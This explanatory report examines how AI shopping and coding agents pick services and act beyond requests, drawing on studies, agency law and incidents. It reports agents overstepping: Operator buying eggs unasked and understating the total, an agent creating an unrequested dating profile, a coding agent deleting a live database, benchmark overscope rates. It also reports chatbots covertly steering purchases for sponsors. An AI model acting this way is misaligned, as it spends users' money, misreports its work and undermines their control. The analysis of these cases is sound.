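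This seems to conflict with ACES, where position strongly affected GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results probably differ because ACES models chose a product directly from the page, while Magentic agents used the search results only to decide whom to write to and committed the customer's money later, when the offers came in. In both studies, order mattered when the model made its final choice.

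Bansal and colleagues found some evidence that taking the first offer can leave customers worse off when offers differ in quality. They measured each customer's benefit as the value of getting what she wanted minus the price she paid. When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, the total benefit fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents with more results contacted more unsuitable restaurants and then accepted a poor offer because it came early, but they did not test this separately.

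A delivery assistant could make the same mistake in a simpler way. If it searches DoorDash first and finds an acceptable pizza, it may never search Uber Eats. If it queries both at once, the company with the faster servers may get the order.

### Prices, ratings and labels

In ACES, all three models preferred products that were cheaper, better rated and more widely reviewed, as a sensible shopper would. For a product that a model picks 10 percent of the time, the table shows how that rate would change if one thing about the product were different.

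| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Gains an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The "Overall Pick" label had by far the largest effect on Gemini's picks. A seller with the label could charge more than twice as much and still be picked as often. The researchers assigned the label at random, so it gave no information about the product.

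Models also make plain mistakes. In another ACES test, the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, and GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 9 percent of the time. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick it in 28.7 percent of trials. Larger differences were easier for the models to detect. If our user's pizza costs $31 on DoorDash and $26 on Uber Eats, a model that has both prices will probably detect the difference.

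The models often favored a few products. Given eight fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit 45 percent of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25 percent of the time. None of the models ever picked the Amazon Basics or Arrow staplers.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people directly. Its system, ABxLab, sits between an agent and a website and alters pages before the agent reads them. In more than 80,000 trials, 17 models chose between two similar products open in separate browser tabs. Some pages carried an added line, such as "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people also made 50 of these choices each.

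For the human shoppers, seeing a product first changed the chance of choosing it by 4 percentage points, a better rating by 5, a lower price by 9.4 and an added line by 9.9. The effects on models ranged up to more than 90 points. Cherep and colleagues conclude that models are far more suggestible than people. They may be right, but part of the gap could come from averaging the choices of thirty people, whose different tastes partly cancel out. A single model at a low temperature applies much the same criteria every time, so even a sensible preference for the cheaper product can look extreme.

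The same uniformity gives users with less common tastes the majority's choice, as any majoritarian default does.

Companies can also get their products picked more often by rewording the descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite the description of one product per category without inventing features. The product's share of picks rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. In three-quarters of the cases the change was too small to distinguish from chance, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini.

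### Well-known names

Many of the tools on RapidAPI are obscure, and the models in ACES could compare products on the page, so neither study provides much evidence about how a model chooses among names it already knows. The best evidence comes from programming.

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave open-ended requests to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Claude Code can install tools and write the code that uses them, so its pick can take effect without further action from the user. The 100 prompts, in 20 categories, included "add user authentication" and "how do i deploy this?", and none named a tool. Ong and Vikati ran each prompt three times with each of three Claude models on four starter projects, skipping combinations that made no sense, and got 2,430 responses. They could identify a main tool in 2,073 of them.

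In some categories, nearly all of Claude Code's picks went to one product. For testing and releasing code automatically, it chose GitHub Actions in 152 of 162 picks, or 94 percent. It chose the payment company Stripe in 64 of 70 picks and shadcn/ui, a set of ready-made buttons and menus, in 64 of 71. For putting a JavaScript project online, it chose the hosting company Vercel every time. These figures leave out responses with no clear pick. Counting those responses lowers Stripe's share from 91 percent to 71 percent.

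If a user says "add email to this site," Claude Code would most likely choose Resend, which made up 63 percent of its email picks. SendGrid made up 7 percent, even though Claude Code mentioned it 55 times as a good alternative. In another 22 percent, Claude Code wrote the email system itself, which an assistant can't do when ordering food.

The project affected Claude Code's choices more than the wording of the request did. For a Python project, it mostly chose the hosting service Railway instead of Vercel. In 136 of the 2,430 responses, or about one in 18, it asked a clarifying question instead of making a pick that the researchers could identify, most often in categories where the right tool depends heavily on the project.

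Ong and Vikati say they can't tell whether Claude Code picks a tool because it is good or because it appears often in the training data. Claude Code also extracted the picks from its own responses, which might have introduced errors. Their firm, Amplifying, presents the findings to tool vendors as "competitive intelligence", which gives it a commercial reason to make the picks sound important. Still, the raw concentration of picks is large enough that none of this is likely to explain it away.

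The study shows that Claude models will choose one well-known company when nothing stops them. The same may be true of food, so that "order me a pizza" brings up whichever delivery company the model has read about most, but the study can't establish that. Anthropic's promise about connected apps doesn't cover the tools that Claude Code installs, so one Anthropic product may list options for a user while another chooses for them.

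### When the model changes

A company can replace the model behind an assistant without changing anything the user sees. Allouah and colleagues happened to observe such a change when Google moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from a preview to the official release. The model switched from favoring the bottom row of the page to favoring the top row, and the products' shares of its picks shifted substantially, even though the products were the same.

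Blankenstein and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek's picks varied strangely between runs of their experiment. They eventually worked out that DeepSeek had updated its model partway through without announcing it, and they had to run that part again. Our pizza buyer would be much less likely to notice such a change. Her orders might go to DoorDash all spring and to Uber Eats from June, even though her apps, settings and request stayed the same.

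The exact figures from these experiments are already out of date, because most of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier and their makers have since released newer ones. Some of the problems shrink as models improve. In ACES, newer models made fewer mistakes about which product was cheapest, and in BiasBusters, larger models were less biased than smaller ones.

Newer models can still be swayed by how a product is framed. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* introduces FramingBench, a test of whether 19 persuasion techniques from advertising and communication research can change how models rank products. Models that answer questions such as "what is the best magnesium supplement?" rely on comparison articles from the web, and an article's framing of a product can carry over into the answer. All seven models tested were susceptible, including GPT-5.4, which is newer than any model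 in ACES or ABxLab. However, the models were ranking products, not choosing a connector.

### What carries over to a delivery app

These experiments differ from the pizza order mainly in when the model sees prices. In ACES and ABxLab, it could see the price of every option before it chose. An assistant that picks DoorDash first and then looks for a pizza has chosen the app without seeing any prices, though it may still pick the best-value pizza there. The finding that models prefer cheaper products is therefore no reason to expect an assistant to pick the cheaper app, unless it checks prices on both.

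The experiments also gave the models very little information about the user. A real assistant might have access to her memberships and past orders, which could easily outweigh the order of a list. Allouah and colleagues found that a short instruction to prioritise price made the models more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, though some position effects remained. Real products also come with their makers' instructions to the model. Blankenstein and colleagues found that rewording such instructions changed which tools the models favoured but did not remove the bias.

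They propose a different fix, in which a small model lists the tools that can do the job and ordinary software then picks one of them at random. In their test, Qwen3-14B made the list. It almost never included a tool that couldn't do the job, but it more often left out one that could. When exactly two tools were suitable, as with our two delivery apps, it listed both for 163 of 300 requests and only one for the other 137.

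A random pick would be fair to the two delivery companies, but it would ignore any preference the user may have. The assistant could show her the list instead, but with a filter no better than this one, she would see only one app nearly half the time and would not know the other was missing.

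## When an action goes beyond the request

An assistant that picks DoorDash for our pizza buyer may have chosen a poor service, but it is still getting her a pizza, as she asked. While ordering, it might also create an account, accept a trial membership, add a drink to reach the order minimum, and pay. She didn't mention any of these actions, and it is less clear that her request covers them.

An action can relate to a request in three ways. A *means* is one of several routes to the result the user asked for. An *incidental step* is normally part of the task, such as typing "pizza" into a search box when ordering one. Anything else is an *unrequested action*, which the user neither asked for nor would reasonably take to be part of her request. An action can be unrequested even if it benefits her, as when she asks only for a pizza and the assistant also books the dental check-up she has been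 putting off.

### The steps of a pizza order

Opening DoorDash is a means, and so is opening Uber Eats, as long as she hasn't named one of them.

Whether the assistant may pay depends mostly on the verb. "Order me a pizza" normally includes paying for it, and a friend asked to do this would expect to pay and be paid back later. "Find me a pizza" doesn't include paying. Google has made Gemini stop before payment, although a request to order would allow it to pay. The user probably has a price range in mind that includes a $31 pizza but not a $90 one. An ordinary tip is incidental to the order in the United States, where most people who order delivery expect to leave one.

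The drink is harder to classify. Suppose the pizza costs $13 and the restaurant has a $15 minimum, so the assistant adds a $2.50 drink to get the order through. If another restaurant nearby sells a similar pizza with no minimum, the drink is necessary only because of the restaurant the assistant chose. An assistant can make almost any step necessary by choosing a plan that depends on it, so the step has to be necessary for the request, not just for the plan. If every restaurant in range has a minimum, a cheap drink is incidental, and most people would rather buy one than go without dinner.

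The same reasoning applies to opening a new account. Our user already has accounts with both delivery companies, so she doesn't need another. Someone without either account might need to open one, unless the restaurant takes guest orders on its own website. Opening an account also means sharing contact details and accepting the company's terms, which is a lot to infer from "order me a pizza".

Signing her up for the trial membership is the clearest unrequested action here. The pizza would arrive without the membership, which might save her a $5 delivery fee tonight and then charge her every month until she cancels.

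A rough check is to ask what will remain after she has eaten the pizza. The account and the membership will, and she will have to close or cancel them. The check doesn't catch an overpriced pizza, which only leaves her with less money.

### What human agents may do without asking

The law of agency deals with this problem for people. An *agent* is a person who acts for someone else, the *principal*, as an auctioneer does for a seller. The usual American reference is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under its section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's free teaching text *Agency* (2025), an agent may do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and also whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Lawyers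 call the authority to do what the principal expressly directed *express authority*, and the authority to do the necessary and incidental acts *implied authority*.

In the casebook's examples, an agent driving a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, but may not sell a house. An auctioneer may accept bids. An agent whose job is to buy first-edition gaming books may sign a purchase agreement. But the agent may not sign if the seller, who bullied the principal at school, has inserted a clause sending any claims about the bullying to private arbitration. So an agent with implied authority to sign a type of document may still lack authority to sign one with a strange clause. An assistant that opens an account with a delivery company accepts all of the company's terms, including any that the user would have refused.

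Section 2.02 also defines a reasonable understanding. If the agent knows that the principal gives a word a special meaning, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would interpret the words in context. For example, if our user says "order" to mean "fill a cart for me to review," an assistant that knows this should fill the cart without placing the order.

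A broad role doesn't authorise an agent to do everything the role makes possible. In *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*, a 2018 case that the casebook describes, a tax and estate planning attorney signed an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form, and the court held that the attorney had no authority to sign it. A user's general permission for Gemini to operate DoorDash is limited in the same way.

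### Where the comparison fails

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, one with a duty of loyalty, between two persons who both agree to it. A language model isn't a legal person and can't agree to anything in this sense, so it is unclear whose reasonable understanding should count. A good standard for designing an assistant or judging its behaviour is still what a sensible human assistant would have understood from the same information. This standard doesn't determine who pays for a mistake. A principal can sue an auctioneer who exceeds his authority, but a user can't sue Gemini and would have to pursue Google or the delivery company instead.

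Under Section 2.02, the agent's view of the task also matters, so an agent who reasonably misreads a vague instruction has still acted with authority. This is fair to the agent, who might otherwise have to pay for the principal's careless wording. Software doesn't need that protection, so for an assistant it makes more sense to start from what the user would reasonably take her request to include.

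A user may still owe the money for an action outside her request, so proving that she never asked for the drink does not by itself entitle her to a refund. Under the doctrine described in Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), an agent's act can bind the principal if the other party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. A delivery company could argue that a user creates such a belief by giving an assistant her login. That argument is harder to make if the company sees only an ordinary order from her account, because it then has no belief about any agent.

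### The $31 eggs

In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator, an early consumer agent, bought groceries for Geoffrey Fowler, a journalist who was testing it and had asked it to find a price. Operator worked in its own web browser, and OpenAI offered it as a preview to subscribers on its $200 plan. Fowler describes the purchase in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* dates the incident to 7 February.

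Fowler asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. Operator needed his logins to search grocery delivery services. He supplied them without thinking about the credit cards he had saved in those accounts.

Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

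The eggs cost $13.19, more than twice the Mercato price. Operator also paid $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag, which brought the total to $31.43. It turned down an Instacart membership. Afterwards it told Fowler about the purchase but gave the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout screen obscured some of the fees.

The switch to Instacart was a choice about how to do the task, since Fowler hadn't named a service. But he hadn't asked Operator to buy anything. He had expressly allowed extra eggs in the Mercato cart, but only to check the price. He wanted the cheapest eggs, and a person who could find them only at double the earlier price would have come back and told him, even though the address, the logins and the word "delivered" arguably pointed towards an order. Paying $3 extra for priority delivery would have been a mistake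 even if he had wanted the eggs, because he was looking for the cheapest carton.

According to OpenAI, Operator should have asked for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. OpenAI didn't explain why the confirmation failed, but it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It had also begun to tighten the confirmation requirements and improve detection of ambiguous situations in which Operator should ask.

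This case is old and involved a preview product. One purchase can't show how often Operator made this mistake, let alone how often current agents do. OpenAI's *Release notes* from late 2026 describe a newer arrangement in which users store a card for an agent's purchases, with an approval step.

### A dating profile from an open-ended instruction

OpenClaw is an agent that people download, connect to a language model and instruct through WhatsApp or Telegram. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes its use by Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student and startup founder in California. His agent created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a site where agents look for partners for their owners, and started screening potential dates. Luo was looking for love, but he hadn't expected the agent to do this, and he felt the profile didn't show who he really was.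 He had no matches when AFP spoke to him.

The agent seems to have gone beyond Luo's request when it created the MoltMatch profile, though his loose wording made this more likely. He had told it to join Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents, and other platforms. MoltMatch fits that wording, since it is another platform and its name suggests that it belongs with Moltbook. But Luo has said that he wanted to explore what the agent could do. Most people would take his instruction to mean sites where the agent posts as itself, and wouldn't expect it to advertise him to strangers.

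The evidence is thin because AFP's account appears to rest on what Luo told its reporters, and it paraphrases his instruction, even though the exact wording matters for judging whether the agent went beyond the request. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told AFP that it can be hard to know whether an agent misbehaved because of poor design or because its user explicitly told it to. Luo's case may be neither, since his instruction had no clear limit and the agent went further than he had imagined.

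AFP also found a popular MoltMatch profile that used photos of June Chong, a Malaysian model who had no agent and did not use dating apps. Andy Chun of Hong Kong Polytechnic University thought that a person had probably linked an agent to a fake account with her photos. If so, the agent may have done what its user wanted, and the person harmed had made no request.

An agent can also take an action nobody requested and still stay within its job. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents whose email connection crashed at night. They logged in again and updated their settings at 3 a.m. "without being asked". The agents needed email for their work, so the repair resembles a driver buying gasoline for a delivery. Their owners might still want to hear about it in the morning, because the agents used login details and changed settings.

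### How often coding agents overstep

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how often agents overstep when an instruction is vague. Their test, UnderSpecBench (July 2026), covers routine maintenance of software systems, such as deleting old versions of code, undoing a release or silencing an alert. The agents' mistakes have equivalents in ordering food. Sending the pizza to the user's old flat would be acting on the *wrong target*. Setting up a pizza delivery for every Friday would be *overscope*, an action broader or more destructive than the task needs.

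The researchers built 69 tasks from documented incidents, security flaws and the known behaviour of tools. Each task has one correct, safe action. The researchers kept the task the same and changed only the wording of the instruction, in three respects:

- how clearly it states the intended action, at four levels;
- how precisely it identifies the target, at four levels, from a full name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several things;
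- whether the action affects a contained system or a shared one, where a mistake would spread to other people and be impossible to undo.

This gives 32 versions of each task and 2,208 instructions in all. The agents worked in sealed-off test environments with confirmation steps switched off. After each run, a program compared the environment with its earlier state to identify what the agent had changed.

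Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of a language model and a *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its calls. Across the combinations, agents hit a wrong target, exceeded the scope or did both in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract describes this range as a share of all runs, but the range excludes runs in which the agent asked, declined or stopped. Over all runs, the range was 27.0 to 46.3 percent. The higher range is more useful for judging how far to trust an action the agent has already taken, and the lower one for estimating how often such instructions lead to an overstep.

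Unclear targets reduced safety the most. Among runs in which agents acted, 67.9 percent were fully safe when the instruction named the target exactly, compared with 8.6 percent when the description was vaguest. That drop is partly built into the test, because an agent that can't tell which "old one" the user means can succeed only by guessing right, and its mistake is acting at all. Agents also exceeded the scope in 31.4 percent of runs when they had the target's exact name. Those failures are harder to excuse, although some of the instructions were vague about the action.

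The agents were hardly more careful when more was at stake, acting in 65.5 percent of runs on contained systems and 64.0 percent on shared ones. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at PocketOS in which an agent, reportedly working on a staging environment (a copy of a system for trying out changes), deleted the company's live database and backups. This disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

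Tasks that went through shared settings, such as the rules that route traffic, were riskier. In the two areas of work with such tasks, the overscope rate was 59.8 and 77.2 percent. It ranged from 14.4 to 37.6 percent in the other seven, where the agent normally had to change a single item. Similarly, a delivery app assistant asked to change the address on tonight's order might change the account's default address instead, which would send next week's order to the wrong place.

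AI models may ask more clarifying questions when their harness has a dedicated tool for asking the user. The model Codex-5.1-mini asked a clarifying question in 10.5 percent of runs in a harness called OpenCode, and in 31.8 percent in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, which has such a tool. Ji and colleagues suspect that the tool explains the difference, but they didn't test this by adding or removing it.

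The extra questions didn't make the agent safer. It overstepped in 32.2 percent of runs in OpenCode and 32.6 percent in Codex, while the share of runs with a correct, safe action fell from 25.3 to 15.5 percent. Judging by these totals, the questions mostly replaced correct actions and runs where the agent would have stopped anyway. A tool for asking helps only if the agent uses it when it would otherwise guess wrong, so the agent also needs a good way to decide when to ask. The choice of model mattered more. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3 percent of runs in OpenCode, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7 percent and acted in 83 percent.

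These rates don't carry over to consumer assistants. Ji and colleagues point out that real systems often add human approval and offer more context, and that their own scoring accepts only one safe action per task even if another might be defensible. The finding about targets seems most likely to transfer. For example, "Get me my usual" has a vague target if the user has ordered three different pizzas this month.

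### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for agents to it on 12 September 2025, seven months after the incident with Fowler's eggs. The notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 updates list no changes to those principles, though both mention unspecified small edits.

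OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) requires the assistant and the user to share an understanding of the assistant's *scope of autonomy*. This scope covers the sub-goals the assistant may pursue, the side effects the user accepts, such as money spent or data used, and the points at which the assistant must pause. A product's design can set the scope, or the assistant can propose one. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the assistant to book everything. The assistant first replies with a short plan that includes a hotel near Canary Wharf, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. The user never mentioned a budget, so the assistant suggests one before it spends anything.

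The assistant must then stay within the scope, even if going beyond it seems best for the user. If a wider scope would help, it should ask. Under this rule, an assistant could suggest the trial membership to our pizza buyer but could not accept it for her, however much money it would save. If a user is in a dispute with a colleague, the assistant may offer advice but must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

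Even within the scope, a separate OpenAI rule says the assistant should minimize side effects and prefer steps that are easy to reverse. In another example, a user asks it to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI's preferred answer offers to show her the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. In legal terms, she has given express authority for the deletion, but OpenAI still wants the assistant to check because a mistake would be hard to undo.

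Some users would find this tiresome. OpenAI also wants the assistant to avoid trivial questions and to assume that a user's preferences resemble those of an average, reasonable person. That would justify ordering a medium pizza without asking about the size. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the aim as filling in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world effects.

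Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. It published *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, on 21 January 2026 and uses it in training. The document says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten. If Claude is fixing one bug and notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them.

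Claude should also respect preferences the user might not think to mention, such as staying with the programming language they are already using. By the same logic, a user who always orders through Uber Eats may expect Claude to use it again. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but they also say that needless check-ins on simple tasks make Claude annoying.

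Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic says something similar about Claude. Models from both companies overstepped in UnderSpecBench.

The two approaches could treat the drink differently. OpenAI suggests recording a scope, with fields such as the tools the assistant may use and the maximum cost. With a $15 limit, ordinary software could block a $15.50 order without relying on the model's judgment. With a $20 limit, the drink would fit the budget, but the assistant would still have to interpret whether it fit the request. Claude is supposed to handle that kind of case by working out what the user would want, which is more flexible but harder for her to predict. Askell and Carlsmith accept this drawback, and they think clear rules make most sense where errors are serious. That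 is a good argument for firm limits on spending and on signing the user up for things, even in an assistant that otherwise relies on judgment.

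## What control the user loses

An assistant can act within its authority and still reduce the user's control. When Gemini opens DoorDash for our pizza buyer, it uses an ordinary means of getting the dinner she asked for. But if she had ordered by hand, she would have chosen between two apps herself. How much control she loses depends on how much the app matters to her and whether she can still switch.

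### What depends on the app

The price difference is the easiest effect to estimate, though only roughly. The Takeout's *DoorDash Or Uber Eats* uses estimates from the website Restolabs for an order with $50 of food and a $10 tip. Fees and tip come to about $27 on Uber Eats and $24.50 on DoorDash, so the user would save about $2.50 with DoorDash. These are averages for a made-up order, and both companies say their fees vary and are often set by algorithms.

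Which app is cheaper can also change from one order to the next. DoorDash said in July 2026 that it was revising its fees to better reflect the distance and effort of a delivery, according to Chowhound's *'Doordash Tried To Scam Me'*. The app that is cheaper for a nearby pizzeria may therefore cost more for one across town. Posted rates are unreliable too. One shopper complained that DoorDash stated a 5 percent service fee on an $11.78 grocery order, which would be 59 cents, but charged $3.42. To be sure which app is cheaper, an assistant would have to fill a cart in both and compare the totals.

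Memberships are continuing commitments and can matter more than a $2.50 gap. Smithson (2026), in *Which food delivery app is the best*, compares DoorDash's DashPass, Uber One and Grubhub+, which all promise $0 delivery fees. If our user subscribes to Uber One and Gemini orders through DoorDash, she may pay a delivery fee she has already paid to avoid. The assistant's choices can also lead her to buy a membership. After three months of DoorDash orders, DashPass starts to look like good value, and buying it gives her a reason to stay with DoorDash.

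How easily the user can undo the assistant's choice depends on when she notices it. While the pizza is in the cart, she can switch in a few minutes, but once the restaurant has baked it, she can't return it.

The user's data is harder to take back at any stage. An order gives the delivery company an address and a record of what the user eats, and cancelling the order doesn't erase them from the company's files. The loss is small in this example because she already has accounts with both companies, and one more pizza order adds little to what they hold. It would be larger if the assistant opened a new account for her, or if she were ordering medicine.

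The choice also affects people who took no part in it. On the same $50 order, Restolabs estimates that Uber Eats collects about $20 from the restaurant and DoorDash about $14. That $6 difference is more than twice the difference for the customer. Some users would want to know this, and some would want to avoid both apps. Restaurant Business' *Can AI help bring down delivery costs* describes an informal test in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each recommended places to get a burger delivered. All three suggested ordering through DoorDash, Uber Eats or Grubhub, though ordering directly from the restaurant was often possible and cheaper for both the customer and the restaurant.

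A $2.50 difference on a weekly order adds up to $130 a year. If an assistant sent a million of these $50 orders to Uber Eats instead of DoorDash, restaurants would pay about $6 million more, though hardly any customers would notice a difference.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case against a silent default rests on three premises:

1. The choice has effects the user cares about.
2. She neither made the choice nor knowingly handed it over.
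3. She cannot readily see or reverse it.

If all of these are true, she has lost control of something that matters to her.

Strictly speaking, a user can lose control of things she doesn't care about, such as which of DoorDash's computers processes her order. The premise about effects excludes those cases. It holds for the pizza order if the user is an Uber One member, or if she orders every week and watches her spending. It probably doesn't hold for someone with no membership who orders twice a year and doesn't care about saving $2.50.

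A user knowingly hands over a choice only if she knows that the choice exists and that the assistant will make it. Someone with two ordering apps on her phone knows that either could take the order, but she may expect the assistant to ask her which to use or to open the one she always uses. If it does neither, it has done something she didn't agree to.

She also had little influence over how much the assistant would decide. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without the user's involvement. The paper sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. When the user is an operator, the agent leaves decisions that depend on preferences to her. When she is a consultant, the agent plans and carries out the work but comes back to her for preferences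 and feedback.

In these terms, the user of Gemini's screen automation approves the payment but only observes the choice of app, and she may not be watching when it is made. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. An agent that can find a restaurant and fill a cart can also ask the user which app to use, so letting it choose without asking is the developers' decision rather than a technical necessity.

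She gets no sign at the checkout that the order could have gone elsewhere, so she may not know there is a choice to reverse. In the burger test, the writer asked the chatbots why they had recommended delivery apps when the restaurant's website would cost less. They answered that the apps can deliver the food and that most people already have an account, but they conceded that direct ordering is often cheaper. When he started over with the same request, Gemini and Claude recommended ordering from the restaurant. One question was enough to reverse their choice, but he writes about restaurant technology and knew what to ask.

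A user who knows about Uber Eats may still keep the DoorDash cart her assistant filled, to avoid filling another. Before the assistant acted, she could have chosen either app with one word. By picking DoorDash without asking, the assistant made Uber Eats harder to choose, so knowing about both apps doesn't mean she has control over the choice.

The argument therefore succeeds for some users and some orders, but it shows only that the user loses control of which company gets the order. Our user still decides whether to buy the pizza, and she can reject the restaurant or the total.

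### Three objections

Whether the choice of service matters depends on the user and the order, so someone has to check before treating it as trivial. For many single orders the choice makes no difference to the user, and an assistant that raised every such choice would be no help. That is a weaker reason for choosing silently on every order. The same default that is harmless to an occasional customer costs an Uber One member money each week, and an assistant that doesn't check for a membership can't tell the two customers apart.

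A second objection is that someone who delegates a goal also delegates the choice of how to reach it. A passenger who asks a taxi driver to take her to the airport leaves the route to him, and it would be odd for her to complain that she never approved each turn. This is right about authority, but a person can authorise something and still have no control over how it turns out. The passenger also has a fair idea of how the driver will choose, because she expects him to look for a quick route. She is delegating a choice made for that kind of reason. Someone who asks an assistant for a pizza would presumably accept "the cheaper app" or "the one you usually use" as a reason. She might not accept "the one that came first in a list", which is in effect how models sometimes choose.

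The objection is strongest when the delegate knows the user well. A human assistant who has worked for someone for ten years can choose the delivery service without discussing it, because her employer can predict her choice and would hear about it if something had changed.

The last objection is that choosing not to choose is itself a choice. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in a 2015 book that people often have good reasons to leave a decision to someone else, such as a lack of time or knowledge, and that forcing them to decide can override what they want. If our user says "whichever app is easiest", she has knowingly handed over the choice, and the premise that she never did so is false. But if she says only "order me a pizza", the assistant can't tell from her words alone whether she decided to leave the app to it, forgot to mention one, or assumed her usual app would open.

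Sunstein's point is also a stronger argument against forcing users to choose than for not telling them about the default. If the assistant announces its default, the user can still choose not to choose by ignoring the message.

### How people react when an agent picks for them

Few studies have observed people while an agent makes a choice they left open. The most useful is *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), by a team made up mostly of Apple researchers. The team first reviewed nine agents that operate screens and interviewed eight specialists in design and AI. From this they listed what matters to users in four areas: what the user asks for, what the agent explains, how the user can intervene, and what the user expects of the agent.

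They then tested the list with a *Wizard-of-Oz* study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. Twenty employees of a large technology company typed requests into a chat window and watched an "agent" work on a website. A researcher in another room was moving the mouse. Participants could press a button to interrupt. Each did six tasks, either on a holiday rental site or in an online shop. In one task, the request matched several items with the same name. In others, the agent got stuck in a loop, selected the wrong option, made a purchase or contacted someone. One task went smoothly.

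The participants disagreed about how the agent should handle ambiguity. One did not want it to assume an answer while they were deciding which product to look at. They worried that it would take them to a different product and they would never learn the first one existed. The complaint about the hidden Uber Eats option was the same. Another participant wanted the agent to report every decision it had to make, but not the obvious clicks.

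Others were content to let the agent guess. One of them compared it to a personal assistant, who ought to know which city the boss is in. A participant objected when the agent chose between two quite different products, but didn't mind a guess when the possible paths led to much the same result. These views fit the idea that the consequences of a guess matter more than ambiguity itself. One participant also wanted the agent to mention the path it hadn't taken, so that they could go back to that point without starting over, which someone with a full DoorDash cart can't do.

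One participant wanted the agent always to ask before making an irreversible purchase. Another expected people to let an agent pay for small things such as pizzas once it had worked a few times. The second comment gives only slight support to the objection about triviality, because the participant was predicting other people's behavior and was talking about payment, not about which company gets the order.

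The study by Cheng and colleagues is good evidence of the reasons people have for minding a silent choice, but not of how common those reasons are. It doesn't report how many people held each view, and its twenty participants were technology workers who already knew about such agents, so they couldn't represent the public. None of them had to choose between two services. They were also watching the screen as part of the study, which made it easier than usual to notice what the agent had done. They generally agreed that they wouldn't follow an agent so closely in real life, and several pointed out that they could then miss mistakes.

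### Steering

*Steering* is influence on the assistant's choice by someone whose interests differ from the user's, such as a seller or the assistant's maker. It is a separate loss from the silent default because each can happen without the other. If an assistant silently picks DoorDash because its tool came first in a list, the user loses control even though nobody has steered the choice. If the assistant instead shows her both apps, praises DoorDash because DoorDash paid for the praise, and waits for her decision, she makes the choice herself and can change her mind, but DoorDash's interest has still shaped the result. A partnership that raises a company in an assistant's ranking would also be steering if the higher ranking didn't serve the user.

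The best evidence that assistants can do this comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In two experiments, 2,012 frequent readers of e-books each browsed a catalogue of real Kindle titles and chose one to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books ranked higher. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

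| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

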